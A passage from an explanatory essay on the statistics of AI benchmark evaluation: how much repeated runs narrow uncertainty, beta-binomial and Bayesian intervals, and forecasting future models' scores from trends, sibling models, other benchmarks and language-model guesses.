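Under this prompt, the between-question part is the larger of the two for all 16 models. On average, about 80 percent of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so repeating them could average out little variation.

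Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition divides the variance of the score by at most 1 + W/B. The median of this ratio is 1.34, so the confidence interval for accuracy on such problems can shrink by at most 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14 percent. Five runs already achieve about 11 percent. The largest possible reduction for any model in these calculations is 23 percent, for Gemini 3 Flash. (The medians leave out two models with inconsistent settings.)

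The pooled interval treats a model's 495 answers as independent. It is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the same problems. Zhou also simulated data sets resembling the results of three of the models. The pooled interval contained the mean accuracy over all such problems in 60 to 72 percent of the data sets, and an interval based on within-question variance alone contained it in 12 to 48 percent. An interval made by resampling the problems and then the runs within each problem contained it in about 95 percent.

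These intervals are all for a mean, so a prediction interval for the score on a new test must be wider. For one run of GPT-4.1 on 99 new problems, the figures in the table give about ± 13 points, compared with ± 9 for its mean accuracy.

If new questions cost nothing, a laboratory should run each question once and spend the rest of its budget on more questions. Writing and checking a question is usually expensive, however. Suppose that a question costs c and each answer costs a. Minimizing (B + W/n)/q for a fixed budget q(c + na) gives

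n = √(Wc / (Ba)).

With the median ratio of W to B, five runs are best when a new question costs about 73 times as much as an answer.

These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many labs use. A higher temperature or more questions of medium difficulty would make repetition more useful.

### How the benefit of repetition depends on difficulty

A beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, can describe how the probabilities pᵢ vary across questions. Its parameters, α and β, are positive, and its mean is α/(α + β). The ratio W/B equals α + β, so this sum alone determines how much repetition can help. When α + β is small, most of the pᵢ are near 0 or 1, meaning the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds on those questions.

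| Distribution of pᵢ | α + β | Share of single-run variance from questions | Largest possible narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Miller's example | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| Wang's model | 1 | 50% | 29% |
| Median in Zhou's study | 0.34 | 74% | 14% |

Miller uses the uniform distribution as an illustration and did not estimate it from data. Wang found that a beta distribution with α + β = 1 fits question-level results well, but fitted it to the combined answers of several models with similar accuracy. Combining models probably makes the questions look less polarized than they are for any single model.

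Wang's main measurements, from December 2025, cover many benchmarks and millions of individual results. They concern the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, where the noise from sampling answers usually exceeds the noise from choosing questions. This seems to contradict Zhou's measurements, but subtracting the scores cancels much of the effect of difficulty, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The randomness in the two models' answers is independent, so its variances add. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling answers.

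Repeated runs can therefore be very useful for comparing models, even when they barely improve the forecast of either model's score. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50 percent must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores the fact that both answered the same questions. The required difference falls to 2 to 4 points if the analysis uses that fact and averages many answers to each question.

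Lowering the temperature makes the runs agree more closely, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about new questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of being right on a true-or-false question is uniform between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes 0 or 1. The within-question variance W falls from 1/6 to zero, and the between-question variance B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wang observed a similar shift for differences between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Sampling noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

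### When the normal model is good enough

A test score is an average of many right or wrong answers, so it is roughly normal if enough of them are uncertain and the mean is not close to 0 or 100 percent. A new test of 100 questions at 64 percent accuracy meets both conditions. Its score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the upper limit of 100 percent is 7.5 standard deviations above the mean.

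A normal curve may suit scores on new questions but not scores on a rerun of the old ones. Qwen-Turbo's total on 99 new problems would have a standard deviation of 4.7 problems, which is wide enough for a normal curve to work well. When the model repeats the same 99 problems, the standard deviation is only about one problem, so the totals take a few values.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using intervals based on the central limit theorem for small tests. Under this theorem, averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

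In their main experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 tests for each accuracy with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal interval fell well short of its stated coverage on small tests. For a stated level of 95 percent, an exact calculation for the same set-up gives average coverage of 50 percent with three questions and 77 percent with ten. The Wilson interval, which computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of the observed one, came close to the stated level even on small tests.

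Their Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior on the accuracy. After k correct answers to q independent questions, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + q − k. Averaging over this posterior gives a beta-binomial forecast for the number of correct answers on a new test. After a perfect score on 20 questions, the forecast probability is 51 percent for another perfect score on 20 new questions and 95 percent for a score of 17 or more.

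The two approaches agree closely on larger tests. After 64 correct answers in one run of 100 questions, the beta-binomial forecast for 100 new questions has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and the normal formula gives 6.8. The beta-binomial needs no separate σ because the accuracy determines the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. For the same reason, the t distribution is not exactly justified for individual answers. Its derivation requires the sample mean and variance to be independent, and Bowyer and colleagues note that they are not independent for such data.

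The Bayesian method's success in the main experiment was partly guaranteed, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with other distributions. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but this problem diminished fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

For questions in groups, they use a model with an overall accuracy θ and a concentration d. Each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). Among the methods they tested, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. If each group consists of repeated answers to one question, d is the ratio W/B, and the model can forecast a new test by simulation:

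1. Draw many pairs of θ and d from the prior.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of correct answers on every question.
3. Select pairs in proportion to their weights, and for each one draw accuracies for the new questions and then the answers.

### Runs that vary more than binomial sampling predicts

So far, we have assumed that repeated answers to a question are independent and have a fixed probability p of being correct. The number of correct answers in n runs is then binomial, with variance np(1 − p). *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially when models work as agents.

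They start from a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then replace the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial that has one extra parameter, the concentration κ. In the usual notation, its variance is

np(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)].

As κ grows, the distribution approaches the binomial. With κ = 4 and five runs, its variance is 1.8 times the binomial variance. The extra parameter markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

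*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find known security flaws, supports the same conclusion. It compares models by their logarithmic score, estimated for each data point from a fit to the others. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 nats higher in total than the binomial version, with a standard error of 21. Allowing flaws to differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones did not improve the score further.

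The better fit could arise even if runs do not influence one another. A Rasch model assumes that every agent finds the same tasks hard, so if one agent is good at a task that similar agents fail, the model will treat its repeated successes as extra correlation between runs. This variation belongs to the between-question part and would not widen the forecast for a rerun. Conditions that all runs in a session share, such as the state of a server, would instead make runs on the same day too similar, so a forecast for the following week would be too narrow. Repeating the tasks on several days would help distinguish the two explanations.

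### New questions from another source

A forecast for a new test also requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that benchmark questions are generally not a random sample of the questions that matter, which differ from one use to another. Zhou's problems, for example, were the most recent ones that were free to view.

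The interval of ± 12.6 points therefore suits a second test that the same people wrote in the same way. If another team writes the test, its average difficulty may differ by an amount that a laboratory cannot estimate from the first 100 questions. The laboratory could estimate this variation from the model's scores on tests by several teams. If the model saw some of the old questions during training, the old score and the centre of the forecast are probably both too high for new questions, and repeating the test will not correct this.

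## Predicting the scores of future models

Suppose a laboratory has released five models in succession, which scored 40, 46, 49, 57 and 58 percent on one benchmark, and wants to forecast the sixth model's score. If it treats the scores as draws from a single normal distribution, the sample mean is 50, the sample variance is 57.5 and the 95 percent predictive interval is 50 ± 23. This interval is very wide, and its centre is eight points below the latest score.

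The scores are not exchangeable. If their order carried no information, five different scores would have a 1 in 120 chance of appearing in increasing order. The constant-mean forecast gives the sixth model only a 20 percent chance of scoring above 58, although each release so far has beaten the one before it.

### A straight line with an unknown slope

A simple alternative lets the mean rise by the same amount with each release:

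yᵢ = a + b(xᵢ − x̄) + eᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the release number, x̄ is its average (3), and the errors eᵢ are independent and normal with variance σ². Because x is measured from its average, a is the expected score at release 3. With S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 10, the least-squares estimates are â = ȳ = 50 and b̂ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)/S = 47/10 = 4.7 points per release.

The scores differ from the fitted line by −0.6, 0.7, −1.0, 2.3 and −1.4 points, and the squares of these residuals sum to 9.1. Fitting the line uses two of the five degrees of freedom, one for the level and one for the slope, leaving three, so s² is 9.1/3 and s is 1.74.

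The bracket in the likelihood now has three terms:

(n − 2)s² + n(a − ȳ)² + S(b − b̂)².

It has no term that mixes a and b, because the deviations xᵢ − x̄ sum to zero. Under the reference prior, a and b are therefore independent given σ, with posterior variances σ²/n and σ²/S. The score of release x* is a + b(x* − x̄) plus a new error, so its variance given σ is

σ² · [1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S].

The last term is the extra uncertainty from forecasting far from the data. An error of half a point per release in the slope shifts the forecast by 1.5 points three releases from the middle of the series and by 2.5 points five releases from it.

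Integrating over a and b contributes two factors of σ instead of one, which leaves n − 2 degrees of freedom. Averaging over σ² then works as before and gives a Student t distribution. Tokdar's course notes, *Prediction*, derive the general version, in which a regression with p coefficients has n − p degrees of freedom. They prove that the plug-in interval falls short of its stated coverage here too. The table applies these formulas to the five releases at the 95 percent level.

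| Release | Centre | Share of variance from the slope | Plug-in ± | Student t ± | Coverage of plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 64.1 | 43% | 3.4 | 8.0 | 73% |
| 8th | 73.5 | 68% | 3.4 | 10.7 | 62% |
| 10th | 82.9 | 80% | 3.4 | 13.7 | 51% |

The plug-in interval has the same width however far ahead the prediction is, because it ignores uncertainty in the slope. For the tenth release, it would miss the actual score about half the time even if the true trend were exactly a straight line.

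### Keeping forecasts between 0 and 100

A straight line eventually passes 100 percent. In this example, the upper end of the interval does so at the eleventh release and the centre at the fourteenth. A common remedy is to fit the line to the logit of the score instead,

u = ln(y / (100 − y)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is zero at 50 percent and has no upper or lower limit. The forecaster computes the t interval for u and converts its two ends back with y = 100/(1 + e^(−u)). This function gives a value between 0 and 100 for every u, so the interval cannot leave that range. It always increases with u, so the converted interval has the same coverage as the original one.

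For the five releases, the slope is 0.19 per release, so the odds of a correct answer rise by about 21 percent each time.

| Release | Straight line in the score | Straight line in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 56.1 to 72.1 | 56.1 to 71.0 |
| 8th | 62.8 to 84.2 | 62.7 to 79.9 |
| 15th | 84.5 to 128.3 | 80.1 to 95.9 |

The two forecasts nearly agree for the sixth release because the logit is almost a straight line between 40 and 60 percent. For the same reason, the five scores are weak evidence about which version is right. The forecasts differ at higher scores because a fixed step in the logit that adds 4.7 points near 50 percent adds only about 1.7 near 90.

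The logit sets the ceiling at exactly 100. If errors in the answer key limit scores to 93, the forecast for the fifteenth release will be too high. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 have infinite logits, so the normal model can't use them as they are.

### Records as maxima

Many charts of AI progress show only the best score among all models tested up to each date. This maximum behaves differently from a typical score.

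The best score rises as more models are tested, even if the models don't improve. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 64 percent, and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2.45 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 67.8 on average, and with twenty models it will be about 68.6. If the winning model were run a second time, its expected score would be 64.

Records also vary less than the scores they come from. The highest of ten scores drawn from the same normal distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.59σ, so a line fitted to records gives a prediction interval that is too narrow and centred too high for an ordinary release.

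A forecast of the next record also needs a different calculation. The record cannot fall, so the linear model's 5 percent probability of a sixth score below 58 becomes the probability that the record stays at 58. If three laboratories each release a model at the sixth step, the best score will be about 0.85σ above the line on average, or 1.5 points if σ is 1.74. Each round of a simulation can draw one line and one σ from the posterior, then draw three scores and keep the highest. Drawing a separate line for each laboratory would be wrong, because an error in the trend affects all three.

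### Forecasts of agent benchmarks for early 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast the best scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified (software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). They first used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For this they fitted a straight line to only the models that set a record when they came out. They then predicted the benchmark score from that rating, using a line on the logit scale fitted to all the models tested.

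They chose this method partly based on backtests, which involve fitting a model to older data and using it to predict newer results. On six other benchmarks, the typical (root-mean-square) error for record-setting models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. A different intermediate measure, based on the models' results across several benchmarks, gave a slightly lower error of 8.2, but fewer of the leading models had the necessary scores.

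| Forecast for January 2026 | Simple set-up | Best public set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | none |

The set-up, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, greatly affects the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up and 62 percent with the best public one.

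Anthropic reported 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. By that measure, the forecast of 87 percent was about six points too high. The paper had warned that its forecast might be too low, because its trend came mostly from models that did not yet use long reasoning before answering. The forecasts for the simple set-up are harder to check against published results, since companies usually report scores from more elaborate set-ups.

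The paper gives intervals for dates instead of scores. Its central estimate for when the best agents would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for matching the human experts on RE-Bench runs from August 2025 to May 2033. These intervals come from refitting the trend to resampled data, and all of them extend further after the central estimate than before it.

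Predicting when a model will reach a given score involves dividing by an uncertain slope, so the range of plausible dates extends further on the late side than on the early side. In the example of five invented releases, a score of 70 is 20 points above the middle of the series, which takes 4.3 releases at the estimated slope of 4.7 points per release. The 95 percent interval for the slope is 2.9 to 6.5. A slope of 6.5 would mean 1.2 fewer releases, while a slope of 2.9 would mean 2.6 more.

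### Predicting a larger model from its smaller siblings

Five scores are very few, but the scores of other models can help. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) combined results for 285 open models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. In their statistical model, each family has its own level on four skills, including mathematics and following instructions. These skills improve with the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and each benchmark depends on a different mix of skills.

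A beta distribution describes the score given the skills. Its mean follows a logit curve that starts from the score of random guessing, for example 25 percent on questions with four options. The prediction interval comes from a simulation with three draws per round:

1. Draw the parameters of the model from a normal distribution around their estimates.
2. Draw the family's skill levels from their posterior distribution, given the scores of its other members.
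3. Draw a score from the beta distribution with these parameters and skills.

As with the sixth benchmark run, the middle 95 percent of the simulated scores is the interval.

Cai and colleagues tested the prediction intervals on about ten held-out models and report that nearly all of the intervals contained the observed scores, but they do not give a percentage. Their simulations measure the coverage of confidence intervals for the parameters, which is mostly near 95 percent but falls to 53 percent in one case. This low coverage probably does little harm to the prediction intervals, because most of their width comes from the scatter in the third draw.

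The test is also easier than predicting the next generation of models. Most of the omitted models were larger versions of models that remained in the data, so the family's skill levels were already partly known. A company's next family may use new training methods, in which case there would be no scores to base the second draw on.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

A new model's first few published scores help to predict the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects 2,604 scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Its method, BenchPress, converts percentages to logits and estimates a general level for each model and each benchmark. It then adds a correction from two further factors, which account for some models being stronger on certain kinds of test.

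The test covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. The method predicted each model's scores using only older models and a few of the new model's own scores, chosen at random. The median error for a typical model was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores. When ten of them are known, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 errors on unknown scores, which explains its reported error of 0.5 points. For the three models with more than 60 scores, where the zeros matter less, the errors with ten known scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points.

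BenchPress also gives prediction intervals. A small neural network first estimates the risk of each prediction from the disagreement among several methods and the amount of relevant data. BenchPress then divides past errors by these risk estimates and takes the 90th percentile of the ratios. Multiplying that percentile by the estimated risk of a new prediction gives half the width of its 90 percent interval. This is a form of conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors without assuming a particular distribution.

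| Level | Width of interval (points) | Relative to 80% | Normal | Student t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 27.0 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 35.4 | 1.81 | 1.53 | 1.81 |

A 90 percent interval therefore extends about 13.5 points on each side, nearly three times the median error of 4.6 points in the main test. The last two columns show how fast the widths of a normal and a t distribution would grow. The errors have heavy tails that closely match a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Small samples may not be the cause of these tails, because any mixture of easy and hard predictions has a similar effect.

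In a separate test on 23 benchmarks, 80 percent intervals contained 79.8 to 80.0 percent of the hidden scores. Their median width fell from 32 to 23 points as the number of known scores on the benchmark rose from 5 to 20. However, the hidden scores came from the same collection as the errors used to set the width. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not measure coverage for the 27 new models, where it could be lower.

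### Intervals stated by language models

A forecaster can also ask a language model to predict scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, its median error was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. The names may have helped it recall published scores, which it could not do for a future model because those scores would not have been published yet.

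These were single guesses. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether language models can state how uncertain they are by asking 11 models for 90 percent prediction intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older news articles. No model reached 90 percent coverage. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1 percent, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, reached 61.5 percent.

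The best result happens to be close to 79.2 percent, the coverage of a 90 percent plug-in interval based on five normal observations. In further tests with three of the models, the shortfall grew as the requested level rose from 80 to 95 percent, because the models widened their intervals by too little.

Coverage was also much worse for large quantities. Most models had coverage above 80 percent for answers between 1 and 10, but most had coverage below 65 percent for answers above 100,000. Models might do better on benchmark scores, which lie on a familiar scale from 0 to 100. But the questions did not include any, so a forecaster should check a model's past intervals before relying on new ones.

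### Errors that the t interval leaves out

The interval of 64.1 ± 8.0 for the sixth release allows for errors in the estimated level, slope and σ. It assumes that the trend is a straight line, the test stays the same and the published scores are a fair sample.

The shape of the trend matters most for distant forecasts. The last gain was only one point, which might be chance or the start of a slowdown. A parabola, which has one more coefficient than a line, allows for a slowdown. It fits the five scores slightly better than the line and gives 61.6 ± 19.5 for the sixth release and 65.3 ± 53 for the eighth. The line's much narrower interval for the eighth release, 73.5 ± 10.7, therefore comes largely from the assumption that the trend is straight.

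A change in the test can be just as serious. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that different testing software can shift a score by more than five points. If the laboratory changed its software before the sixth release and this shifted all scores by five points, the interval's chance of containing the new score would fall from 95 to about 84 percent.

Selective reporting affects both the centre and the width of the prediction interval. Suppose companies publish a score only when it lies above the trend. The published scores then average 0.8σ too high, and their standard deviation is 0.6σ instead of σ. A forecaster who fits a line to them gets an interval that is too narrow and cannot detect the problem from the published data. Even if every published score is accurate, the forecast applies only to scores that a company chooses to publish.

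### Model averaging

When the trend is uncertain, we can average the forecasts of several models, weighting each by how well it explains the data. The weights should be posterior probabilities, but improper priors such as the reference prior don't determine them when the models have different numbers of coefficients. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a close fit and penalizes extra coefficients, gives rough weights instead. For the five releases, these are 56 percent for the line, 44 percent for the parabola, and almost zero for the constant mean.

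The averaged forecast for the sixth release has a 95 percent interval of about 49 to 76, compared with 56 to 72 for the line alone. For the eighth release, the interval is 32 to 99, which is too wide to be very useful. A laboratory can narrow it with a prior that makes sharp bends unlikely, if the history of other benchmarks supports that assumption.

Averaging over statistical models helps only if at least one of them is close to the truth. A line fitted to the scores and a line fitted to their logits give almost the same forecast for the sixth release, so averaging them would hardly widen the interval. If a new training method changes the trend, both forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

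### Calibration on past forecasts

Comparing past forecasts with the actual scores is a more direct check, because the errors include the effects of wrong trends and changed tests. The invented series allows two such comparisons. A line through the first three scores predicts 54 for the fourth release, which scored 57, and a line through the first four predicts 61.5 for the fifth, which scored 58. The plug-in intervals, ± 2.4 and ± 2.8, miss both scores. The t intervals, ± 28.4 and ± 9.9, contain both, but the first is so wide that it would have contained almost any plausible score.

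With more forecasts, the forecaster can set the interval's width directly from past errors. If the next error is exchangeable with m earlier ones, it will be smaller in absolute value than the largest of them with probability m/(m + 1). A 95 percent interval therefore requires at least 19 past forecasts. With fewer, the forecaster can assume a distribution for the errors and rescale the intervals. For example, intervals with 79 percent coverage need to be about 31 percent wider to reach 90 percent if the errors are normal, and about 42 percent wider if they follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

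The earlier forecasts should also look as far ahead as the new one. Some of the test periods in Pimpale and colleagues' backtests lasted only two months, and they acknowledge that such tests provide little evidence about longer forecasts. Intervals based on two-month errors would be too narrow for a forecast made a year in advance.

Errors pooled from many benchmarks contain less information than their number suggests. In the data of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, a single factor accounts for 78 to 90 percent of the variation among models that share a set of benchmarks. One unexpectedly strong model would beat the forecasts on most benchmarks at once, so twenty forecasts for the same month may amount to only a few independent checks.
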